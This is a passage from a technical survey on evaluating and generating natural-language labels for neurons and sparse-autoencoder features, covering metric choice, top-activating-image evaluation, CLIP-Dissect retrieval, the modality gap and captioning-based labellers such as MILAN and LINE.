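AUPRC summarises precision over every cut-off on $c_t$, and balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of inactive images that the label leaves out. Recall never falls when a label gets broader, because extra labels can only cover more of the active images. Precision falls about half the time when labels are deleted at random, because random deletion leaves it unchanged on average.

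WPMI, the metric behind CLIP-Dissect, passes with some settings and fails with others. AUPRC with the roles of label and activation swapped fails only when the concept appears in about half of the images.

### Rare features hide the error

Most of the failures occur because the metric gives credit for images where the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active on exactly 100 of 10,000 images. One label is too broad and covers those 100 images plus 100 others, while another is too narrow and covers only 50 of the 100. Each label's scores follow from the metrics' definitions.

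| Metric | Exact label | Twice too broad (200 images) | Half too narrow (50 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Inverse AUC (CoSy) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The broad label is wrong on half of the images it picks out, yet accuracy only drops to 0.99 because the label correctly leaves out 9,800 inactive images. Balanced accuracy does no better at 0.995, because it averages perfect recall with the share of inactive images that the label correctly leaves out (9,800 of 9,900). F1 and IoU ignore those 9,800 images and correlation gives them little weight, so all three fall much further.

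Accuracy and balanced accuracy become less sensitive to an overly broad label as features get rarer. For an ideal feature with activation frequency $\gamma$, doubling the number of images the label covers lowers accuracy by $\gamma$ and balanced accuracy by $\gamma / (2(1-\gamma))$, while F1 always falls by a third. Among the simulated neurons that were active on at least 10% of images, nearly every metric except recall changed when the extra labels were added. At 0.2%, the average frequency in Dreyer and colleagues' CLIP dictionary, doubling lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.001, the threshold below which Oikarinen and colleagues count no decrease.

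The metrics that pass need more images, however. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived how far a measured score can stray from its true value because the probe dataset is only a sample. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of images that the metric actually uses. Accuracy uses all 10,000 images in the example, for a margin of 0.014. IoU for the broad label uses only the 200 images where the label or the activation is present, for a margin of about 0.10. In the researchers' simulations accuracy also settled fastest, but that is little reason to use it, since it settles on 0.99 for a label that is half wrong. When a concept was present on only one image in 1,000, CoSy's version of AUC and the metric they call recall (precision in the sense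 used above) were much noisier than IoU.

### Why top-activating images measure only recall

In the most common human evaluation, raters see the images that activate a feature most strongly and judge whether the label fits each one. The score is the share of images it fits. Raters fill in only two of the four boxes, true positives and false negatives. They never see an image that could be a false positive, so a label that applied to every image would get a perfect score.

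The practice of measuring only recall persists because it requires fewer judgements. Recall needs judgements only on the active images, while F1 and correlation also need them on the rest, most of which are unrelated to the label. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warned that overly broad explanations, with good recall and poor precision, can create an illusion of interpretability, but noted that measuring precision was extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. The crowdsourced evaluation in *Beyond Top Activations* estimates correlation across all inputs, which shows that evaluations with human raters need not be limited to recall.

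Adding a few random images to the strong ones doesn't fix this. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this top-and-random sampling with 25 images from the strongest 0.2% and 25 random ones. In the example above, each random image has a 1% chance of being one of the 100 that the broad label wrongly covers. The chance that the 25 random images include at least one of these is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%. In the paper's simulation, the score fell in 22.6% of trials at this frequency and in 2.7% at a frequency of 0.1%.

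Simulation in language models has the same weakness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The test by Bills and colleagues uses five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the random ones include it only about 5% of the time, so the label usually gets a perfect score despite a precision of 0.5. *Rigorously Assessing* also reports results for 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. When tested on examples of what each label described, they had a mean F1 of only 0.56. Simulation score and F1 were almost uncorrelated among these labels (−0.1), probably in part because all 300 had similar simulation scores.

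Chiaburu and colleagues' patch-level score for vision SAEs also uses five strongly activating images and five random ones. It is somewhat better at catching labels that are too broad, because even a strongly activating image has many inactive cells, and a label that covers the whole scene loses points there. But only the random images can show that a label also covers things absent from those scenes.

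The detection test by the EleutherAI researchers has a milder form of the problem. It uses equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, so its accuracy is balanced accuracy. Replacing accuracy with F1 wouldn't help. With 100 active and 100 random inactive images, the broad label in the example would wrongly cover about one inactive image, and its F1 would be 0.995 instead of the 0.67 it gets on the full dataset. F1 passes the two tests only if the sample reflects how rare the feature is, or if the evaluator corrects for the sampling.

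### Why generated images miss a narrow label

Scores that use generated images have the opposite bias and tend to miss labels that are too narrow. If the pets neuron has the label "dog", the generator draws only dogs, so the only evidence that the label is too narrow would come from cats among the control photographs. CoSy's AUC pools all the controls, so if 1% of them are cats, the cats can lower the score by at most 0.01.

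A stricter metric would create a new problem. The control photographs probably also include some dogs, but these aren't labelled as dogs because only generated pictures count as having the concept. These photographs would activate a neuron that responds only to dogs, so they would look like false negatives. An evaluator can't tell them apart from the cats that show that "dog" is too narrow for the pets neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that evaluators who rely on generated images can only use metrics that ignore missing labels, and that nobody should use these scores alone.

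This may also help explain Ferrando and colleagues' reversed ranking, since a label with too many conditions loses almost nothing on generated images.

Generated images test precision well, so Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining them with a separate measure of recall. Another option is to have a model judge whether the label applies to each image, including the controls, instead of assuming that it doesn't apply to the controls. Recent work on labelling vision neurons still uses generated images but increasingly adds a second test. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports the neuron's mean activation and AUC on images generated from the label, and also the correlation between its activations and a simulator's predictions. Only the correlation can penalise a label that is too narrow.

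### Neurons with known meanings

A metric that responds to random damage may still score a real alternative label above the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested metrics on units whose meaning they knew, mostly output neurons, each of which stands for one class. They scored over a million neuron-label pairs and checked whether each metric ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. They graded each metric by the area under the precision-recall curve of its ranking, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores close to 0.

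Averaged over ten setups, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test, so this check barely separates it from F1. Recall scored 0.67, correlation on a top-and-random sample 0.66, and Spearman correlation 0.09. The researchers think metrics that use the full range of activations do better because a cut-off discards information and no single cut-off suits every neuron.

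The most informative comparison, which the averages hide, comes from one image classifier trained on ImageNet. When the candidate labels were the 1,000 class names, recall scored 0.999, about as good as correlation. These labels hardly overlap, so almost any metric can tell them apart. The researchers then added 400 broader categories and units that stand for them. Recall fell to 0.08 and MAD to 0.19, while F1 was still 0.88 and correlation 0.94. A benchmark can therefore greatly overrate a bad metric if all its candidate labels are equally specific.

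Those figures come from ImageNet's own annotations. When SigLIP judged which images fit each label in the same setup, correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.70 and F1 from 0.88 to 0.70. The judge's mistakes therefore affected the results more than the choice between correlation and F1. AUPRC scored highest with SigLIP, at 0.75.

### What a pass is worth

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Failing is a reason not to rely on a metric alone, but passing doesn't establish that the metric is good. The tests also check only whether the score falls, which doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. In the example above, F1 was 0.67 for both the broad and the narrow label, so someone who wants to repair the label also needs precision and recall to see which way it is wrong.

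F1 and IoU can also give vague labels high scores when a feature is active very often. The features in Chiaburu and colleagues' densest SAEs, for example, are active on half of all patches. If a feature is active on half of all images, a label that applies to every image has an F1 of 0.67, while a label that correctly picks out a fifth of the active images, and no others, has an F1 of 0.33. Correlation is safer for such features. It gives 0.33 to the second label and no score to the first, because correlation is undefined for a label that never varies.

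Even a metric that passes the test can fail with a poor cut-off. F1 and IoU detected the missing labels for only 57% of the output neurons in a place classifier, probably because the cut-off counted only a few images as active while each label applied to many more. Removing a label from half of its images then also removes about half of the true positives, so the score hardly changes.

Cosine similarity has a different weakness because it depends on a neuron's average activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the units in a bird classifier, cosine similarity's grade in the ranking check fell from about 0.9 to under 0.05, although the added constant doesn't affect what the units respond to. Correlation didn't change, because it subtracts each vector's mean before computing cosine similarity. For SAE features that are almost always at zero, the mean is tiny and the two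 scores nearly agree.

The tests add and delete labels at random, whereas a real label that is too broad covers related things. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore replaced the random additions with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and the random deletions with a narrower category. The same five metrics passed. Some failing metrics improved, with balanced accuracy rising from 0% to 65% on the extra-labels test, possibly because the broader categories added more images than the random doubling did.

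The label "bird" for a feature that responds to branches is both too broad and too narrow, and neither version represents this case. The metrics that pass should penalise such a label, but only if the probe dataset contains birds without branches or branches without birds. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an equivalent example for text. If a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the dataset, any metric gives the label "Tom" a perfect score. About half of the language-model features the paper examined had near-perfect descriptions, and the descriptions of the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

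Random images are unlikely to include near misses, so McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, suggests taking them from other features. The proposed test pairs each feature with those whose activations are most similar and collects inputs that activate only one of the pair. A judge given only the label then picks the input that activates the labeled feature. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. McCann has not run the test, but it would catch the label "bird" if the dictionary also has a feature that does respond to birds.

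McCann's evidence that the problem is common is weaker. Of 722 features that people had labelled in two small language models, 82% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". These 101 are spread across 18 layers and two models, so the label could be faithful for many of them. Some of the annotators' notes do suggest that a label is too broad. For example, one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra contexts.

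A good metric also doesn't help if the test reveals its answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that in the fuzzing test, which relies on marked tokens, a rule that ignores the label and checks only whether the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features. Language models that read the label reached 0.838. The solution is to repeat the test with another feature's label. On texts without the marking clue, real labels had a mean simulation correlation of 0.33, and shuffled labels had 0.01.

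*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) uses a similar control in a method for interpreting the neurons of a code model, citing Oikarinen and colleagues' tests as a precedent. The method shuffles which prompts count as containing a concept and recomputes the result many times. Under this method, the neurons should be interpreted only if the real result exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

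## Where does choosing labels with CLIP go wrong?

CLIP retrieval is the fastest way to generate a label, but it always returns a word from its list, even when none fits.

### How CLIP-Dissect picks a word

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) developed label retrieval for neurons, and later work has applied the same procedure to SAE features. The procedure needs the model under study, an unannotated probe dataset, and a word list, usually the 20,000 most common English words.

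1. CLIP turns each probe image into a vector $I_i$ and each word into a vector $T_j$. Their inner products fill a matrix, $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$, with one row per image and one column per word.
2. The model under study processes the same images. Averaging the neuron's activation over all positions in an image gives one number per image, so the neuron's list of activations is as long as a column of $P$.
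3. A scoring function compares the neuron's list with every column, and the word with the highest score becomes the label.

This took under four minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50, where MILAN needed 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than four hours.

Label accuracy depends heavily on the function used to score the match between the two lists. Cosine similarity, the obvious choice, does badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng compared scoring functions on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, with the 1,000 class names as the word list. Averaged over four probe datasets, cosine similarity found the right name for 10% of the neurons, and the function they chose found it for 77%.

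That function starts from the images that activate the neuron most, a set called $B$. For each image $x_i$, it converts the row of $P$ into probabilities over the word list and then multiplies a word's probabilities over the images in $B$:

$$p(t \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{a P_{it}}}{\sum_j e^{a P_{ij}}} \qquad p(t \mid B) = \prod_{x_i \in B} p(t \mid x_i)$$

$$\text{score}(t) = \log p(t \mid B) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

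The last term corrects for common words. $p(t)$ is the average of $p(t \mid B)$ over all the neurons in the layer, so a word like "photo", which fits the top images of most neurons, loses much of its advantage. Without this term, the method would rank words by how close they are to the average CLIP vector of the images in $B$, because the denominator in $p(t \mid x_i)$ is the same for every word.

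The version that Oikarinen and Weng recommend gives the strongest image a weight of 0.998, the hundredth a weight of 0.97, and every image after that a weight of zero. An image with weight $w$ contributes $\log(1 + w(p - 1))$ to the sum, where $p$ is short for $p(t \mid x_i)$. Even the strongest image can lower the sum by at most 6.2 if a word doesn't fit it at all, so one odd picture can't rule a word out. However, the number 100 is fixed. If an SAE feature is active on only 30 probe images, the 100 weighted images include 70 on which it is inactive.

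### Retrieval always returns a word

Suppose a feature responds to branches and the word list contains only "bird", "submarine" and "keyboard". The feature's three strongest images show a bird on a branch, a bird among blossoms, and bare branches with berries. The similarities below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them with the formula, using $a = 10$ and equal weights, without the correction for common words.

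| Word | Bird on a branch | Bird among blossoms | Bare branches | $p(t \mid B)$ | $p(t \mid B)$ without "bird" in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.129 | – |
| submarine | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.131 |
| keyboard | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.118 |

"Bird" gets by far the highest probability, although it is only close to correct. If "bird" is not in the list, "submarine" comes first for the same pictures, with a slightly higher probability than "bird" had. The probabilities over the list always add up to one, so they measure how well a word fits compared with the others, not how well it fits on its own. With 20,000 words, removing one would hardly change the others' probabilities, but the method would still have to return one of them.

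One remedy is to reject labels with low scores. Oikarinen and Weng suggest a cut-off of 0.16. They rated how well labels fit each neuron's top images, with 1 meaning that the label fits, and chose the cut-off so that the labels above it average 0.75. By that rule, 20% to 30% of neurons in two image classifiers have no simple label. The rejected labels still averaged 0.53, so the cut-off discards many that fit at least partly.

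### Naming a feature by its decoder vector

An SAE trained on CLIP's own image vectors allows a shortcut. Its decoder vectors lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so the two can be compared without any images. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, give the feature with decoder vector $d$ the word

$$\arg\max_{v}\; \cos\big(d,\, T(v)\big)$$

where $T(v)$ is the text vector of word $v$. They reason that $d$ is what the SAE would output for an image in which only this feature is active, and that CLIP's training pulls the vectors of images and their captions together.

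This method doesn't use the feature's activations, so the name is closer to an output-based label and may not fit the images that activate the feature. Rao and colleagues found that names with higher cosine similarity tend to describe the activating images more accurately.

They also compared the names with human annotations on SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs. After they dropped features with weak matches, the remaining named features had an IoU of 0.18 with the annotations. Searching for each attribute directly with CLIP gave 0.22, so much of the shortfall seems to come from CLIP itself rather than the SAE.

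Imperfect names can still be useful. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, and limited it to five features per class. When they kept only the features related to birds, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% on water birds photographed on land, and from 71.3% to 86.6% on land birds over water. However, a person can check ten features by eye but not a dictionary with thousands.

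Naming by decoder vector also returns a word however well or poorly it matches. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) therefore accepts a name only if its cosine similarity is above 0.42, that similarity is more than twice the next-best word's, and no other word matches the same feature better. Only 140 names passed in the paper's main SAE, enough for 2.3% of its 6,144 features. The highest count for any SAE of that size was 238.

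We can infer little from these figures about how many of the other names are wrong. The word list came from image captions on the web and includes "blue", "blau" and "bleu". Such words match a feature almost equally well, so a feature that clearly responds to blue could fail the second check.

The result of the first check depends on whether the SAE's learned offset is subtracted from the text vectors, as it is from the image vectors. When the researchers subtracted it, the highest similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.2, so no name would have passed the 0.42 threshold. Yet more than 95% of the words still had the same best-matching feature. The ranking of matches is much more stable than the similarity values, so it is hard to set a threshold that also works for other SAEs.

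### The right word is not on the list

Rao and colleagues found two features named "bridge", one active on arch bridges and the other on suspension bridges. When they removed "bridge" from the list of candidate names, the names became "prague" and "lisbon". Each city has a prominent bridge of the matching type, so the errors are understandable, but an auditor would think the features represented places. When the researchers instead added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature got its own accurate name.

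Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the list of candidate labels matters on ImageNet's output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. They compared each chosen label with the class name using a sentence encoder unrelated to CLIP. The mean cosine similarity rose from 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words to 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. When the list consisted of the class names, the similarity was 0.97 and 95% of the labels were exactly right. This is the best case for retrieval, and nobody has such a list for hidden neurons or SAE features.

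A single word often can't express what a feature responds to. Redness outside a skin lesion, which the earlier melanoma classifier used as evidence, needs at least a phrase. Oikarinen and Weng tried joining pairs of words, but to save compute they considered only the 100 best single words for each neuron. Their method therefore can't find the right phrase if neither half scores well alone.

Another problem is that a short list of candidate labels gives many features the same label. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used CLIP-Dissect to label an SAE with 65,536 features from a list of 1,197 visual concepts. CLIP-Dissect assigned 1,153 of these concepts, so each label covers 57 features on average. Someone who searches for one of these labels gets dozens of features with no indication of how they differ.

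Only 28% of the words in the list of 20,000 common words were the label of at least one feature. Kulkarni and colleagues see this as a sign that the SAE fails to represent many concepts. That may be partly true, but a word also goes unused if another word always scores slightly higher. If "sofa" scores higher than "couch" on every feature, "couch" counts as a missing concept even if the dictionary has a feature for couches.

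The probe dataset can lack the concept too. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to label ImageNet output neurons with only pictures from CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds. It still found the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It correctly labelled two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP rated those pictures as slightly more like a heron than the other pictures were. These labels are correct, but they don't apply to any of the images used to choose them. They would fail a faithfulness test on the same images, while a caption describing the dolphins would do better.

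### Image and text vectors lie apart

Both forms of retrieval assume that the vectors of an image and a matching word are comparable. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy completely separate regions of the shared space, which they called the modality gap. All the vectors have length 1, and the centres of the two groups are 0.82 apart. They explain that each encoder maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and that two encoders with different random starting weights have different cones. Training then preserves the distance, because it requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, which is possible even if all captions are far away.

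The cause of the modality gap is still in dispute. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including the training loss, too little training and biased data, and notes that two attempts to narrow the gap in trained models may have made them perform worse. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes the gap as still pronounced in many CLIP-like models.

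A gap of this kind need not harm retrieval. If every text vector $t$ were shifted by the same vector $c$, then an image $x$ would have similarity

$$x \cdot (t + c) = x \cdot t + x \cdot c$$

with each word. The extra term $x \cdot c$ is the same for all words, so their order doesn't change. Only absolute numbers would suffer, such as a cut-off of 0.42. Zaigrajew and colleagues subtract the average image vector from images and the average text vector from texts, which removes a shift of this kind.

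Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that the shift differs from concept to concept. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors, then paired the features that tended to activate on the same image-caption pairs. In CLIP, the two features in one pair both respond to baseball, but the cosine distance between their decoder vectors is 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. For a pair that responds to policemen, the distance is 0.50, or 60 degrees. Distances stayed well above zero even for the most strongly correlated pairs, and the researchers found the same pattern in three other models.

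When shifts vary in this way, a wrong word with a smaller shift may end up closer to the feature than the right one. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens to labels. Some of the distance could also come from imperfect pairing, for instance if an image feature for baseball pairs with a text feature for baseball players.

Even when a single SAE is trained on both images and text, a feature for a visual concept is hardly ever active on the matching word. Giving such an SAE a word and seeing which feature becomes active is therefore not a reliable way to avoid the comparison. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both images and text for four models, including CLIP, and measured what share of each feature's total activation comes from images. For most features, the share was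 close to either 0 or 1.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many of these features point in directions that hardly distinguish images from text. They attribute the split to the step that keeps only the largest activations. If images consistently produce slightly higher values for a feature than captions do, that step keeps the feature for images and drops it for captions, even when both contain the concept. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MP SAE described earlier, which picks its features one at a time, finds more features that respond to both images and text.

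### Naming a feature by the words that activate it

Another solution is to change CLIP's training so that no SAE is needed. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of coordinates in CLIP's output vectors 72-fold, to 55,296, and set negative values to zero. After training on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, fewer than 1% of the coordinates were active on a typical input, and each coordinate served as a feature. Most of these features respond to both images and text.

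Labelling then doesn't require comparing vectors. Qin and colleagues ran a list of 98,619 words through the text encoder and recorded which words activated each feature most. One feature responds to the word "dog" and to photographs, drawings and logos of dogs. They report that the top words and top images match closely for most features.

Their examples also include less clear-cut cases. One feature is active on British currency, buildings and food, but the words that activate it most are mainly names of cities. "British" would be a good label, but the top word alone would be too narrow. Another feature combines the dog rose with its fruit, the rose hip. Labels can also become outdated during training. One feature responded to "goatee" early on, later to "Ryan Gosling", and at the end to "David Beckham".

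Labels for Sparse CLIP's features describe a different model from ordinary CLIP. Compared with an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, Sparse CLIP was slightly better at classifying images and slightly worse at matching images to captions. Qin and colleagues note that their findings about these models don't transfer directly to existing ones. Someone auditing a model already in use can't retrain it just to get better labels.

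### Stripes, backgrounds and fine detail

A label chosen with CLIP can't be more precise than CLIP's own recognition. Qin and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, which classifies pictures by matching them with class names, reached 89.6% accuracy on pet breeds and 85.5% on dishes, but only 24.6% on types of aircraft. A feature specific to one type of aircraft would therefore often get the name of another. Larger models do better, and the dense CLIP that Qin and colleagues trained for comparison reached 50.8% on aircraft. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may also fail in specialised fields such as astronomy unless it uses a version of CLIP made for them.

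CLIP can also choose the wrong labels for neurons that detect textures, colors or backgrounds. In the early layers of an ImageNet classifier, Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron labeled "zebra" that probably detects stripes and another labeled "underwater" that probably detects blue. A third neuron responds to white backgrounds, but its label doesn't describe them. Human annotators also chose "underwater" for the blue neuron, so that error is not unique to CLIP.

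Both steps of the procedure discard information that would prevent these mistakes. CLIP summarises the whole picture in one vector, in which the main object tends to dominate. Averaging the neuron's activations over the picture removes any record of where the neuron was active. In the probe images, stripes mostly come with zebras and blue mostly with water, so the label names the scene instead of the stripes or the colour. The white background is the worst of the three cases for an auditor, who could not guess it from the label.

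CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled several colour neurons and one that responds to printed text, so retrieval can handle simple visual properties if they are not tied to a familiar object.

Numbers and relations are harder to judge. Zaigrajew and colleagues found a feature for groups of three with the name "trio", and Papadimitriou and colleagues mention one for "two women", so CLIP's vectors carry some information about small numbers. "Trio" is a single word, but no single word describes a relation such as one animal chasing another, so a list of single words contains no correct label for CLIP to choose.

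### General words

Retrieval can also favor words that are too general. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that "mammal" may be close to the decoder vectors of both a cat feature and a dog feature. Rao and colleagues found two features named "tree", one for Christmas trees and one for trees in fields. Naming by decoder vector does not correct for common words, and general words have an advantage because they roughly fit many features.

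The correction in CLIP-Dissect reduces this advantage, but only relative to the other neurons in the layer. If few of them respond to animals, "animal" has a low $p(t)$ and receives hardly any penalty, so the same feature could get a different label in a different dictionary. The method can also overcorrect, because a word with a tiny $p(t)$ can be chosen on a modest match. Most of the errors that Oikarinen and Weng describe are of this kind, such as "zebra" in place of "stripes".

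Whether retrieval tends to produce generic labels or the opposite depends on the word list and the scoring function.

### CLIP as labeller and judge

Kulkarni and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to evaluate features as well as to label them. Their SAE, trained on one layer of the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA, has 65,536 features, and they gave each feature two scores:

- The interpretability score is the CLIP-Dissect score of the winning word, which is the same quantity that the method maximises when it chooses the label.
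- The steerability score comes from an intervention. The researchers set the feature to a high value while LLaVA processes a white image, and ask for a one-word description. They then measure how similar the answer is to the CLIP-Dissect label, using a sentence encoder.

The paper counted a score as high if it was above the average for all features. By this standard, 12,348 features (18.84%) were both interpretable and steerable. The paper presents this as evidence that most SAE features are not directly useful.

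The 18.84% is a relative figure because the cut-offs are averages, so it would stay the same if every feature's two scores doubled. Of all features, 38.7% were above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steerability. If the two scores were independent, 17.0% of features (38.7% × 43.9%) would be above average in both. The table shows the same calculation for all four groups.

| Interpretability | Steerability | Observed share | Share if the scores were unrelated |
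|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 36.3% | 34.4% |
| high | low | 19.9% | 21.7% |
| low | high | 25.0% | 26.9% |
| high | high | 18.8% | 17.0% |

The observed shares are all within two percentage points of these values. This supports the paper's claim that an interpretable feature need not be steerable, but it doesn't show that only a fifth of features are good. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead used the average score of the CLIP layer's own neurons, without an SAE, as the cut-off for steerability, the share of features high on both interpretability and steerability rose to 29.14%.

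Both scores also depend on the label. One feature labeled "toiletries" made LLaVA answer "strawberry". The feature may have little control over the output, or it may represent strawberries and have the wrong label. The steerability score is low in either case, so some of the features that the paper classes as hard to steer may simply have bad labels.

The interpretability score depends on which model does the matching. The same SAE scored 0.154 with one CLIP model and 0.220 with another of the same type. Comparisons between SAEs seem more robust than absolute scores. Kulkarni and colleagues modified an SAE by removing its lowest-scoring features and adding new ones for concepts from a list, and the new version scored higher than the original under all seven matching models they tried.

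Even so, the new features had an advantage in this comparison. The researchers trained them to reproduce a CLIP model's judgements of which concepts an image contains, then graded them with CLIP-Dissect. They used a larger CLIP model for grading than for training, but two models of the same type can share mistakes, such as confusing stripes with zebras. The improved SAE's CLIP-Dissect score was 58% higher than the original's (0.244 against 0.154). Its monosemanticity score, which involves no text, was only 8% higher (0.556 against 0.517). The two scales aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this difference if part of the CLIP-Dissect gain came from agreement between CLIP models.

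Judging labels with CLIP doesn't always favour labels chosen with CLIP. On ImageNet's output neurons, Oikarinen and Weng compared labels with the true class names using both CLIP's text encoder and an unrelated sentence encoder. With CLIP's encoder, their labels scored 0.79 and Network Dissection's scored 0.69. With the unrelated encoder, their lead was much larger, at 0.53 to 0.30. This test compares only text, however, so CLIP's mistakes about images don't affect the grading. They would if the researchers scored the labels by CLIP similarity to images.

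## Where does captioning the strongest images go wrong?

A captioning model labels a feature from a handful of images, usually the ones that activate it most, so anything those images happen to share can end up in the label. Its advantage over CLIP retrieval is that it can describe features that no single word covers. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced the captioning method MILAN, gives the example of a neuron in a scene classifier that is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone.

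### From a trained captioner to a prompt

MILAN represents each neuron by its 15 top-activating images, with masks that show where the neuron is active. Annotators described the image sets of 20,000 neurons, three people to a neuron, and the researchers trained a captioner on these descriptions. For a new neuron with image set $E$, the captioner proposes 50 descriptions $d$, and MILAN picks the one with the highest

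$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

The second term in MILAN's objective penalises descriptions that people would write for almost any neuron, much as CLIP-Dissect penalises common words. MILAN still sometimes gives a vague label, or describes the surroundings instead of the regions the masks highlight.

Later methods replaced the trained captioner with general-purpose models. Describe-and-Dissect, introduced in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), adds crops of the most active regions to the probe dataset. One model captions each top image, and GPT-3.5 summarises the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then draws ten pictures of each candidate, and the method chooses a label mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron.

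MAIA, from the same year, is an agent that runs its own experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses it to label SAE features. The agent can retrieve top-activating images, generate images, edit existing ones and measure the feature's activation on any of them. It must choose a label after 25 rounds.

Much current work uses a single prompt instead. Ferrando and colleagues give the explainer the five strongest images. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a grid of the 20 strongest images with heatmaps. The prompt also includes a question about whether the neuron has one meaning, so the explainer can answer that the images have nothing in common.

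The way a prompt marks the active region matters. *From Activation to Intervention* gave GPT-5.6 a feature's top images and asked which of two new bird photographs activates the feature more. The model was right 70.6% of the time when a heatmap marked the active patches and 67.0% when coloured outlines did (chance was 50%). But a heatmap leaves the whole scene visible, so the explainer may name an animal when the feature responds to the background.

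Hiding the rest of the scene can also hide what caused the activation. A vision transformer mixes information across the whole image, so the patch where a feature is active may not be the patch that caused the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature for roaring faces that requires eyes and a nose as well as the open mouth. If a mask keeps only the mouth, the explainer has no evidence that the eyes and nose matter.

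### Revising a label in rounds

*LINE*, from April 2026, doesn't caption images at all. Its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives only words and scores:

1. The method starts a scoreboard with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones.
2. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
3. An image generator draws five pictures of the concept.
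4. The neuron's mean activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score.
5. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, which the method scores in the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model proposed "flat surface", which scored 0.11, and then "weightlifting", which got the highest score, 1.46. In the remaining rounds it kept proposing gym equipment, including "dumbbell" and "barbell" again, and did not explore why pool tables activate the neuron.

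The researchers compared LINE with older methods on 100 neurons from each of six networks. They scored each label with CoSy's AUC on generated images and with the correlation between the neuron's activations and SigLIP's predictions on real images.

| Method | AUC, generated images | Correlation, real images |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, best label from the first scoreboard | 0.90 | 0.045 |
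| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

For a quarter of the neurons, the language model proposed the winning label, so a fixed word list misses some good labels. But the ten rounds raised the AUC by 0.05 and the correlation by only 0.002. The AUC measures nearly what the rounds maximise, activation on generated pictures, and in the main experiment LINE and the test used the same image generator. When LINE used a different generator from the test, its AUC fell to 0.93.

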